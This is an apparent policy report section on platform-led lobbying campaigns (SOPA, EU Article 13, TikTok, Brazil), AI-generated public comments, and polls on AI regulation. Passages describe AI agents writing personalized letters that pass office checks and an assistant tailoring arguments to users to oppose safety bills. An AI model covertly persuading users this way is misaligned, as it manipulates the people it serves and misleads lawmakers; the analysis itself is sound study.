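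In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists then at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would treat AI-written emails differently from those written by people. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including guns, taxes and health care. Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the other half, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Kreps and Kriner wrote for Brookings that reply rates differed by only 2 percent overall and did not differ at all on three of the issues.

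A reply doesn't mean a legislator changed position, and an office may answer mail it suspects is machine-written. But GPT-3 wrote much less well than today's models, so legislators would probably find it even harder now to tell machine-written mail from mail written by people.

The best-known real case occurred in Southern California in June 2025, when the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a regional pollution agency, considered small fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board's agenda items typically attract fewer than half a dozen comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that agency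 insiders thought the emailed comments had almost certainly influenced the vote.

The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about the messages. That is alarming but hard to interpret, because people who never wrote are probably more likely to answer such an inquiry, and some real signers forget. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so about 4 percent would have had to respond for all the messages to be real. That rate is higher than the response to Uber's or Stand With Crypto's appeals, but it is possible.

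The evidence does not fully support the headline's claim that AI comments "swayed" the decision. CiviClick's software can help users write individual letters, but neither the company nor the consultant who ran the campaign explained how they had used it. The board also had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any penalties on gas appliances.

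Environmental campaigners have asked California prosecutors to investigate, and CleanTechnica (2026) reports similar allegations against CiviClick over gas projects in North Carolina. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a San Francisco Bay Area rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the letters, and the agency's staff then recommended delaying the rule for a year. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the council did not say what the money was for. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio officials have also received a wave of apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

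These cases involve agencies and local officials who normally hear from few people. Senate staff would hardly notice eighty-five letters. State legislatures, where most American AI safety bills begin, fall somewhere between the two.

### Agents that write for their owners

Personal AI agents could make the letters even harder to assess. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts their owners connect. No company appears to have used such agents to mobilize users so far, but doing so would be simple.

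Suppose a developer asks its users to oppose a bill. One user taps "yes," and her AI agent finds the right legislator and writes a letter. If the agent can read her email, it can mention the bakery she runs and the hours she saves on invoices. The letter goes out from her own address in unique wording. If the office writes back to check that she exists, the agent can answer that too. The letter would pass every check that congressional staff described, whether she sincerely opposes the bill or barely thought about it.

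In the short run, this would help a company that moved first, particularly in a state where legislators still assume that a detailed personal letter took an evening to write. The advantage probably wouldn't last, because supporters of a bill can use agents too. Groups that want stricter AI rules, such as ControlAI and PauseAI, already offer tools for writing to politicians. Once offices receive thousands of moving letters from both sides, they have little reason to trust any of them.

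Staff would then rely more on contact that AI agents can't easily supply, such as office visits, questions at town halls and calls from people they know. Citizens with free time and organized groups with a budget are best able to make this kind of contact. A developer could pay to bring users to a hearing, as Airbnb did, but that takes months of work and far more money per person than a notice in an app. With messages so easy to produce, user mobilization would lose much of its original appeal to platform companies.

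## When mass campaigns stop a law and when they fail: copyright and TikTok

Congress has abandoned legislation because of a flood of near-identical messages, even though such messages may be weak evidence of how strongly people feel. In January 2012 websites and their users protested against two American copyright bills, and congressional leaders shelved both within two days. In July 2018 the European Parliament rejected a copyright proposal after a similar campaign, but it approved a revised version two months later. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and within about a day a House committee voted 50 to 0 against the company. All three campaigns reached millions of people, so size alone can't explain their different outcomes.

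### The blackout that stopped SOPA and PIPA

Film studios and record companies had long complained that American courts couldn't reach foreign websites that offered pirated copies. Two bills were meant to reach those sites through the American companies that dealt with them. Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced the broader Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in October.

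Under PIPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*, the attorney general could have asked a federal court for an order against the web address of a foreign site that engaged in piracy. American companies that ran domain name servers, which direct a browser to the right machine when someone types an address, would then have had to stop connecting people to the site. Search engines, advertising networks and payment companies would have had similar duties. Copyright owners could also have gone to court themselves. SOPA added heavier criminal penalties for streaming copyrighted work.

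Supporters said that piracy was hurting the economy and that counterfeit drugs sold online were endangering the public. Critics called the bills internet censorship and warned that interfering with domain names could damage how the internet works.

The bills seemed likely to pass. Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce supported them, as did members of both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved an earlier version 19 to 0 in November 2010.

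*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed how the opposition grew. The researchers collected 9,757 online stories published over 17 months and mapped which sites linked to which. For more than a year, the opponents were mostly technology news sites, such as Techdirt, and advocacy groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. On November 16, 2011, activists held an "American Censorship Day," when websites pretended to censor themselves and sent visitors to a page for contacting Congress. In December, a Reddit user proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, which sold web addresses and supported SOPA, and the company dropped its support the next day.

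Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, had meanwhile asked its volunteer editors whether the encyclopedia should close for a day in protest, and more than 2,000 took part in the decision. Reddit announced on January 10 that it would go dark on January 18, and Wikipedia announced on January 16 that it would join. By then the White House had answered a petition with more than 50,000 signatures, saying it did not support the bills.

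On the day of the blackout, 162 million people saw the black page that replaced Wikipedia's articles, and more than 8 million American readers used it to look up their representatives, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia blackout affirms overwhelming support for free and open Internet* (2012). Google kept its search engine running but covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition, which more than 7 million people signed. Channel Daily News reported that the activist group Fight for the Future counted 115,000 participating websites, 4 million emails and 8 million attempted calls to lawmakers. The number of calls is doubtful because it is about the same as the number of people who looked up a representative on Wikipedia, many of whom probably never tried to call.

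ProPublica's *SOPA Opera update* tracked what members of Congress said about the bills before and after the blackout:

| Position | Start of January 18 | Early January 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

At least six co-sponsors withdrew that day, and ProPublica found no member who announced new support. Senator Marco Rubio of Florida said on Facebook that he no longer supported PIPA, which he had co-sponsored, and urged Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid not to rush it to a vote (ABC News' *Amid Internet Blackouts, Support for Anti-Piracy Bills Dwindling in Congress?* (2012)). On January 20, Reid postponed the vote on ending debate, and Smith put off the House committee's work on SOPA. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

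The count is rough, since ProPublica relied partly on readers to report changes and had no "leaning no" category before the blackout. Still, it shows that the protest converted few supporters. The number of supporters fell by 15, while the number of opponents rose by 70, mostly because previously silent members declared their opposition. PIPA still had more than 30 co-sponsors after the protest, according to Publishers Weekly's *After protest, legislators withdraw support for SOPA, PIPA*.

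Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to withdraw their support. PIPA lost four of its 16 Republican co-sponsors on the day of the blackout but apparently only one of its 23 Democrats, according to idobi's *What did SOPA Blackout accomplish?*. Constituents were calling members of both parties, so the calls don't explain this difference. Republicans also faced pressure from conservatives. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, had announced the day before that it would include the bills in its scorecard for voters, and the founder of the conservative blog RedState had threatened to find primary challengers for SOPA's supporters.

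### Whether companies or activists led the protest

The bills' supporters blamed the technology companies. Chris Dodd, a former senator who led the Motion Picture Association of America, said the companies were turning their users into "corporate pawns." He also called the blackout an "abuse of power," according to The Week's *Are websites' SOPA blackouts an 'abuse of power'?* The Hill's *Music executive* reported that the head of the recording industry's trade association wrote that Google and Wikipedia had presented opinion as fact.

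Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) makes a more careful case that companies mattered. In the first three quarters of 2011, Google spent $7.1 million on lobbying and the Motion Picture Association spent $1.3 million, but these figures include spending on other issues and leave out the Chamber of Commerce and the record companies. The number of lobbyists is more informative. The internet industry had 246 and big media companies had 241, so the protesters did not face a much stronger lobby. But these similar numbers can't explain why support collapsed in a single day, and Fortune accepts that public anger was the immediate cause.

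Organizers of the protest told Channel Daily News that large companies had been among the last to join. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thought his side would have lost again if the fight "had been left to just the tech companies." He said that in many cases the companies' own communities had pushed them into joining.

The links that Benkler and colleagues counted in the debate support the organizers' account. Over the 17 months, other sites linked to Techdirt 337 times, the Electronic Frontier Foundation 315 times and Google 64 times. But links measure only one kind of influence, which is who shaped the argument. Google collected 7 million signatures through its home page without needing links from other sites. Benkler and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't observe private meetings and calls.

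The activists seem to have supplied the argument and the tools for contacting Congress, and the big websites most of the audience. Wikipedia, the largest site to go dark, is run by a nonprofit, and its editors had debated the blackout in public for weeks. This makes SOPA the best evidence for the view that users speak for themselves, although most of the people who saw the black page took no part in that debate.

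### YouTube and Article 13

In 2016, European law generally let sites such as YouTube host whatever their users uploaded, as long as they removed pirated material after a complaint. That year the European Commission proposed a new copyright directive whose Article 13 would have made such sites responsible for stopping infringing uploads. Musicians and record companies expected this to give them more bargaining power over payments from YouTube. Critics pointed out that no company could check every video by hand, so sites would have to use automatic "upload filters," which can't reliably tell piracy from parody or quotation.

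*Brussels gripped by lobbying war over copyright law* (Zampa, 2018) described a contest between media companies and Paul McCartney on one side and large technology companies and internet freedom activists on the other. LSE's *The interest group politics of online content regulation* (2023) reports that the European consumer association BEUC and European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, sided with the technology companies against the copyright directive.

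The opponents won the first round. On July 5, 2018, the European Parliament voted 318 to 278, with 31 abstentions, against the text its legal affairs committee had prepared (DW's *European Parliament rejects copyright law* (2018)). The directive survived, but Parliament would not start negotiating with national governments from that text, and every member could now propose changes to it.

Both sides lobbied through the summer. On September 12, Parliament approved an amended version 438 to 226, with 39 abstentions. The new text excluded small companies, which gave hesitant members a reason to change their minds. Record companies and publishers also had two months to organize after their defeat. SOPA's supporters never got that chance because congressional leaders did not bring the bills back.

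YouTube made its loudest appeals only after this vote. In October its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, asked the site's video creators to speak out under the hashtag #SaveYourInternet. She warned that Article 13 as written threatened their livelihoods and could prevent millions of people from uploading (Euronews, *YouTube CEO calls on creators to rally against E.U. copyright legislation*, 2018). Unlike a ride-hailing company's customers, each of these creators could pass the message to an audience of their own.

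In November, YouTube's *Lyor's Letter* (2018) told musicians that the Parliament's version would reduce the music industry's income from the site. Five music industry organizations called the company's campaign "fact-free fear-mongering," according to CREATe's *Further criticism of YouTube "scaremongering and misinformation"* (2018). It also mentions reports that YouTube was showing pop-ups about the article.

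About five million people signed a petition against the proposal. On March 23, 2019, tens of thousands of people marched against it, most of them in Germany. Parliament held its final votes three days later. Members first voted 317 to 312 against considering any amendments, which ruled out a separate vote on deleting Article 13, by then renumbered Article 17. Several members said afterwards that they had pressed the wrong button. Their corrected votes would have reversed the result, but such corrections don't change the outcome of a vote. Parliament then passed the directive by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions.

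The protesters fell five votes short of getting a chance to remove Article 17 from the directive. LSE's statement that they were five votes short of stopping the directive slightly overstates this, because they might still have lost the vote on removing the article. Lawmakers had also softened the article along the way, for example by exempting sites where programmers share open-source code.

### The claim that the messages came from bots or Google

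Members of the European Parliament received so many similar emails that some of them doubted real people had sent them. IP-Watch's *European Parliament rejects starting negotiations* (2018) reported that Axel Voss, the German member who led work on the directive, said in the July debate that the campaign against it was "based on lies." In February 2019 another German member, Sven Schulze, noted that the messages filling his inbox came from Gmail addresses and suggested that Google was behind them. The addresses were poor evidence, since Gmail is one of the world's most popular email services. Protesters soon marched with signs saying that they weren't bots.

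Google did help the campaign, and not only through YouTube's appeals. It belonged to a trade association that helped fund Copyright 4 Creativity, a coalition that ran a website for contacting members of Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Copyright Directive* (2018) criticizes both sides and argues that rival business lobbies drowned out other critics. Many of the emails looked alike, probably because they were form letters from such sites, though real people may still have sent them.

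The marches are much better evidence of real support than the emails or the petition, because marching can't be automated. Techdirt's *Don't Believe Those Who Wish To Diminish Digital Rights* (2018), a post republished from a law blog after the July vote, argued that treating the opposition as Google's doing was insulting and had caused the directive's supporters to lose that vote. The claim about the vote is hard to check, but telling constituents that their opposition isn't real is unlikely to calm them down.

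*Saving the internet*, a study of the directive based on newspapers, legislators' social media posts and interest groups' websites, finds that the platforms' campaign drew attention to the issue across the EU but persuaded members of Parliament only in some countries. It succeeded in Germany but failed in France, where newspapers were already critical of big technology companies and the public favored stricter rules for online content, so the argument that the directive would protect artists was more convincing.

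The law, the companies and much of the message were the same in both countries, so the comparison suggests that trust in the companies affects whether a campaign works, as Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power predicts. However, France also has a long tradition of protecting its film and music industries, and two countries are too few to separate the effect of that tradition from the effect of distrust of Silicon Valley.

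### TikTok's calls to Congress

On March 5, 2024, members of the House introduced a bill that would bar American app stores from carrying the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it within about six months. The sponsors feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or to influence what they saw.

TikTok responded almost immediately, notifying users from March 6 that they should "speak up" against a "total ban," according to The Star's *US House vote on TikTok ban suggests broader prism* (2024). Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reported that a pop-up asked users to "stop a TikTok shutdown" and tell Congress to vote no. Users who entered their zip code got a button that called their representative's office. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, and calls soon overwhelmed congressional phone lines.

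The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on the afternoon of March 7. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) described such a vote as highly unusual and interpreted it as a sign of members' anger. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the calls "only exposed the degree" to which TikTok could manipulate and target a message, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*. In the House China Select Committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024), the bill's lead sponsors, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, described the pop-up as an attempt to intimidate members.

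They also accused TikTok of misrepresenting a forced sale as a ban, which one congressional staffer told The Star was "straight-up disinformation." The notice was misleading because it left out the option of a sale, but Americans really could have lost the app, since ByteDance might refuse to sell or the Chinese government might not let it.

The calls may also have hurt TikTok because of who made them. Techdirt, which opposed the bill, mentions callers who told congressional staff that they spent all day on the app. A member of Congress worried about TikTok's hold on young people could take such a call as a reason to support the bill.

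It's harder to show that the campaign left TikTok worse off than silence would have. The bill had prominent sponsors in both parties before anyone called. Committee members also heard from security officials in a classified session on the day they voted. President Joe Biden said on March 8 that he would sign the bill if Congress passed it. The calls clearly failed to slow the bill and made some members angrier, but the committee would probably have approved it anyway.

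The full House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 votes to 65. Congress then put a revised version with a longer deadline into a foreign aid package, and Biden signed it on April 24. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025. TikTok shut down for American users the next evening, a day before the deadline. It came back within hours, after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law right away.

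Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. In November 2025, the app was still widely available (Techdirt, *The TikTok 'Ban' Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds*, 2025). The next month, TikTok signed a deal to put its American business into a joint venture with investors including the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025). ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. In August 2026, the administration lifted the ban on using TikTok on federal devices (Sunil, *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*, 2026).

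TikTok lost in Congress and in court, but its users were never without the app for more than a few hours. Their attachment to it may have helped. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, but he now credited it with helping him win young voters. Culpepper and Thelen expect politicians to make this sort of calculation, and it didn't depend on users' phone calls. But one of the Republican Party's largest donors was also an investor in ByteDance, and Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) is scathing about the resulting deal. Trump's reversal therefore isn't clear evidence of users' power.

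### Google and Telegram in Brazil

Brazil's Senate passed a bill against online disinformation in 2020, and the lower house planned to vote on it in early May 2023. The bill would have given large platforms new duties to deal with illegal content. Just before the planned vote, Google put a link to an argument against the bill below the search box on its Brazilian home page. The government's consumer protection agency intervened, and Google took the link down. The agency also ordered Google to tell users about its possible conflict of interest, according to MercoPress' *Brazilian justice minister to take legal action against Telegram* (2023). The lower house postponed its vote.

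A week later the messaging app Telegram sent its Brazilian users a message saying that Brazil was about to pass a law that would "end free speech," Digital Journal reported. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, ordered the company to delete the message and send another calling it "flagrant and illicit disinformation." If it refused, Telegram faced a 72-hour suspension and a fine of 500,000 reais, or about $100,000, for every hour of delay. Telegram complied, according to Malay Mail (2023). Moraes had already ordered Google, Meta and Spotify to remove messages against the bill. On May 12 he opened an investigation into the heads of Google and Telegram in Brazil after a complaint from the speaker of the lower house (MercoPress, *Google and Telegram CEOs under investigation in Brazil*, 2023).

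The government's leader in Congress, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues, said such abuses made it clear why Brazil needed the regulation, according to The Brazilian Report's *Telegram moves against Fake News Bill*. McMorris Rodgers said almost the same about TikTok ten months later. Yet the bill never got its vote, and in 2024 the speaker handed the subject to a new working group. The companies weren't solely responsible, because conservative and evangelical legislators also opposed the bill and its supporters were unsure of a majority. The companies escaped regulation only until June 2025, when Brazil's Supreme Court made platforms liable for some of their users' posts without waiting for Congress.

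A U.S. court would be unlikely to issue an order like Moraes's, because the First Amendment protects a company's political messages. If an AI developer sent the same appeal to its users worldwide, it might be lawful in California but grounds for a suspension elsewhere.

### Which explanations fit the cases

| | SOPA and PIPA | Article 13 | TikTok | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were lawmakers divided? | Most had not taken a position | Yes | Not much | Yes |
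| Did organized opponents fight the campaign? | Yes | Yes | Mainly lawmakers and security officials | Yes |
| Did the companies have independent allies? | Many, and they led | Many | Some, but with little time | Mainly conservative politicians |
| Could users see the threat? | Yes, thanks to the blackout | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Did the campaign display the power at issue? | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
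| Result | Both bills shelved | Delayed, softened and passed | Passed | Stalled |

The visibility of the threat is the easiest explanation to reject, at least on its own. A visible threat helps a company get people to call legislators, but it doesn't make the legislators agree with them. TikTok's users stood to lose the whole app, yet their campaign failed most completely. Most people who used Wikipedia in 2012 would probably have noticed nothing for years if SOPA had passed. The blackout worked partly by showing them a loss that the bill might never have caused.

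The presence of organized opponents doesn't explain why some campaigns succeeded and others failed either. The studios, record companies and Chamber of Commerce that backed SOPA were at least as formidable as anyone who campaigned against TikTok. They lost because the campaign against the bill happened in a day and they had no time to respond. In Europe, the record companies and publishers had from July to September to respond. New York's taxi drivers and their allies had three years between the city's first attempt to cap ride-hailing cars, which Uber defeated, and the second, which Uber failed to stop. A surprise campaign seems to work best when lawmakers don't return to the subject.

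Divisions among lawmakers fit the results better. In the European Parliament's vote on amendments, three members could have changed the outcome by switching sides. The House committee was unanimous on the TikTok bill, which would have passed there even if 24 members had switched. But lawmakers' positions can shift quickly. The Senate committee that approved SOPA's predecessor was also unanimous. It mattered in 2012 that about four in five members of Congress had not yet said where they stood, because they could oppose the bills without reversing themselves. The White House had also come out against SOPA before the blackout, whereas it supported the TikTok bill.

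Independent allies help explain why the campaign against SOPA succeeded. The protest included liberal and conservative groups, the volunteer-run Wikipedia and thousands of small websites, so Dodd's complaint about corporate pawns was not very convincing. LSE cites research showing that, on issues that attract a lot of public attention, alliances of businesses and civic groups win more often than either does alone. TikTok also had allies, including the American Civil Liberties Union, but the committee voted two days after the bill appeared, and the calls staff received came from users prompted by the company's pop-up. The campaign against Article 13 lost even though consumer groups, digital rights activists and crowds of street protesters supported it. Allies seem to make a company's campaign more believable without guaranteeing that it will win.

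The remaining explanation is that a campaign may demonstrate the power that a law aims to curb. SOPA was about piracy, so Google's home page protest gave nobody a new reason to want stricter piracy laws. Supporters of the TikTok bill feared that the app could influence Americans on command, and TikTok then got large numbers of them to call Congress within a day. This explanation doesn't seem to fit ride-hailing. States that saw petition campaigns also adopted stricter safety rules, but Uber's petitions didn't make riders look less safe.

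Brazil shows the limits of this explanation. Google and Telegram displayed their power over public debate while Brazil was debating that power, and officials said so. This led to court orders and an investigation, but it didn't win the bill a majority. Such a display probably matters most to lawmakers who already distrust a company, and it doesn't help them much if too many of their colleagues disagree.

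For AI developers, the size of this risk would depend on the law and the method. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly concern catastrophic risks, and an ordinary email from a developer to its customers would reveal nothing about those. But an assistant could bring up a safety bill in conversation, learn what each user cares about and tailor its argument to fit. Lawmakers who worry that AI systems could manipulate people on a large scale would then have an example from their own constituents. A developer that had only wanted to stop an audit requirement might face a law against political persuasion by chatbots.

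## Whether people who use AI side with its developers on safety rules

If mobilization works best when users share a company's goals, AI developers have a problem, because most Americans who frequently use AI want the government to regulate it more. A developer could still find millions of users who disagree, but would have trouble reaching them without also reaching the far larger number who want stricter rules.

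### What frequent users think of regulation

The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that sampled people at random and separated them by how often they use AI. It asked 1,320 American adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

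| AI use in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Once to a few times | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Many times or almost every day | 63% | 29% | 6% |
| Everyone | 68% | 22% | 8% |

Heavy users are more satisfied with the current rules than other people, but they aren't keener on deregulation. Six percent of them think the government has done too much, about half the share among people who never use AI. The survey included just 483 heavy users, so the seven-point gap between them and light users in the first column could be due to chance.

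Two polls from October 2026 gave similar results. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) found that 73 percent of daily users thought the government was doing too little, compared with 76 percent of all 2,980 adults polled. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66 percent overall. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57 percent wanted more regulation. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but its results are close to those of the two university surveys.

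People might answer differently if they thought regulation had drawbacks. In the summer of 2026, Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 adults to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59 percent chose strict regulation and 25 percent chose minimal. The sample wasn't random, and the published summary doesn't break down this answer by how often people use AI. It does report that 48 percent of daily users are worried about AI, close to the 50 percent of all adults.

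Independent checks on developers, which Illinois now requires, are especially popular. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. When Navigator asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose AI companies. A developer that asked its users to oppose audits would be opposing the kind of rule they probably like best. Still, few respondents have likely read a bill, and a campaign could change some minds by describing a particular audit as wasteful.

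According to the theory of platform power, users also have to trust a company before they will take its side. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin asked adults whether they trusted big technology companies to do what is best for society when developing data centers. Seventy-one percent of adults, and most daily AI users, did not trust them at all. The question was about data centers, so people may have more trust in the company that makes their chatbot.

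But even users who trust a developer may not oppose regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation. Respondents also compared pairs of hypothetical AI policies with varying features. On average, they preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation and gave authority to governments rather than private bodies.

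A company can generate many messages to Congress even if most of its users don't agree with it. Heavy users make up about a third of American adults in the Annenberg survey. If 6 percent of them think there is too much regulation, that is about 2 percent of adults, or roughly 5 million people. If 1 in 100 of those people wrote to Congress, it would receive about 50,000 messages, close to the number Stand With Crypto generated in its campaign against Caroline Crenshaw.

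A developer would have difficulty finding the users who want less regulation. A notice sent to every heavy user would reach about ten people who want more regulation for each one who wants less, and some of those who want more might write to Congress to say so. The developer could first ask users what they thought of a bill, then offer an email form only to those who opposed it. This would resemble how Airbnb selected its hosts but take less effort, and it would mislead lawmakers in the same way if they took the letters as typical of AI users.

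Most people who want stricter rules won't write to anyone either. In Navigator's October poll, 21 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, while 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. But the figure for AI was up from only 7 percent in December 2025, so a developer has less chance than it had a year ago of winning while the public is thinking about something else.

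### How wording changes answers on state laws

Opinion on preemption is much less settled, and poll results vary widely with the wording of the question. Three polls from November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, show this effect.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters for *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology industry group TechNet. YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults a plain question. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* (2025) reports a poll that the Institute for Family Studies, a family policy think tank, ran with YouGov about the plan to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

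| Poll | What it asked about | For national rules or preemption | For state rules or against preemption | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy or 50 states mandating their own | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| YouGov | The federal government blocking states from passing AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Congress blocking state regulation through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |

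Neither the TechNet poll nor the Institute for Family Studies poll is a good guide to how many people have a firm view. TechNet's respondents could not say they were unsure, and they had just answered questions about China winning the AI race. The Institute for Family Studies result may partly reflect dislike of putting an unrelated measure into a military bill.

TechNet also tested whether arguments would increase support. It gave people statements in favor of a single standard, such as the claim that 50 sets of laws would hurt small companies, then repeated the question, and support rose from 71 to 75 percent. The arguments made much less difference than the choice of question, so a company designing a petition should probably spend more effort on what it asks people to sign than on persuading them.

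Many people want federal rules without wanting to stop the states from making their own. In Annenberg's survey from February and March 2026, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead, and 15 percent chose the states. Heavy users favored federal leadership slightly more, at 57 percent. But 73 percent of voters wanted both levels to regulate AI in a May 2025 poll, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. When YouGov (2026) repeated its plain question to 1,099 adults in the spring, 31 percent supported blocking state laws and 40 percent opposed it.

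A developer would therefore do better to ask users to support one national standard than to ask them to oppose a safety law. But users and the company may have different standards in mind. Someone who signs a petition for national rules may want Congress to be stricter than California, and could feel cheated on learning that the company wanted weaker ones.

Competition with China is the developers' most promising argument, but support for it also depends on the question asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a random-sample poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center conducted in September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent too slowly. Asked to rate the government's priorities one at a time, about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Slightly under half gave competing with China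 that rating, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

People are less sure about safety rules when a pollster makes them choose between safety and staying ahead of other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from the same month. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly likely to value the American lead. By contrast, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a poll in which voters put safety measures ahead of winning the AI race. A message about China would probably work best with Republican users, and only against a bill that clearly slowed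 American companies down, which a disclosure law does not.

### What users would notice

Disclosure and audit laws don't take away anything users would notice. Companies might eventually pass the cost on through higher prices, but an audit costs very little per user when a company has hundreds of millions of them.

Users might react differently to a rule that took a model away. Italy came close to testing this in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI on March 31 to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also used tools that hide a person's location. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

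Italian users apparently depended on ChatGPT enough to look for ways around the block, but these workarounds made a political fight less urgent. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time. An American suspension under the FRONTIER Act would affect people who have since built it into their jobs, and it could last longer than Italy's four weeks.

Delays are harder to use in a campaign because people rarely miss a model they have never tried. A company could make the loss more visible by releasing the model abroad first or by advertising what it could do. More frequent refusals fall in between. Users notice when an assistant stops answering a question it used to answer, but they can't easily tell whether a law or the company's own policy is responsible.

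### Attachment to GPT-4o and the boycott of ChatGPT

The strongest evidence that users care about particular models is their reaction when OpenAI chose to withdraw GPT-4o. On August 7, 2025, the company released GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT without warning. Some people treated GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and many others preferred its warmer style. They complained on Reddit and X, some canceled their subscriptions, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to specific models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

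That September, OpenAI began switching some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to a more cautious model. Subscribers protested again, this time against a safety measure. They wanted to choose the model themselves and resented the company for changing it mid-conversation. Their complaint is the best available evidence of how people might react if a law made assistants more restrictive.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests from its most devoted users. The company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. With about 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, that would be roughly 800,000. The percentage understates how many people liked the model, since free users couldn't select it, but it suggests that the most devoted were a small minority.

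A developer might hope to direct this kind of anger at lawmakers if a safety law removed a popular model. Unlike OpenAI in 2025, it could truthfully blame someone else. But users who called lawmakers might hurt its case, as TikTok's did. Several families were suing OpenAI over suicides that they said GPT-4o had encouraged. Hundreds of calls from people who said they couldn't live without a chatbot would be unlikely to reassure a legislator who worried about emotional dependence on them.

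Users can also turn against a developer because of its politics. In early 2026, activists launched a boycott called QuitGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. The boycott grew quickly at the end of February, after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had already moved to cut off Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its assistant, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

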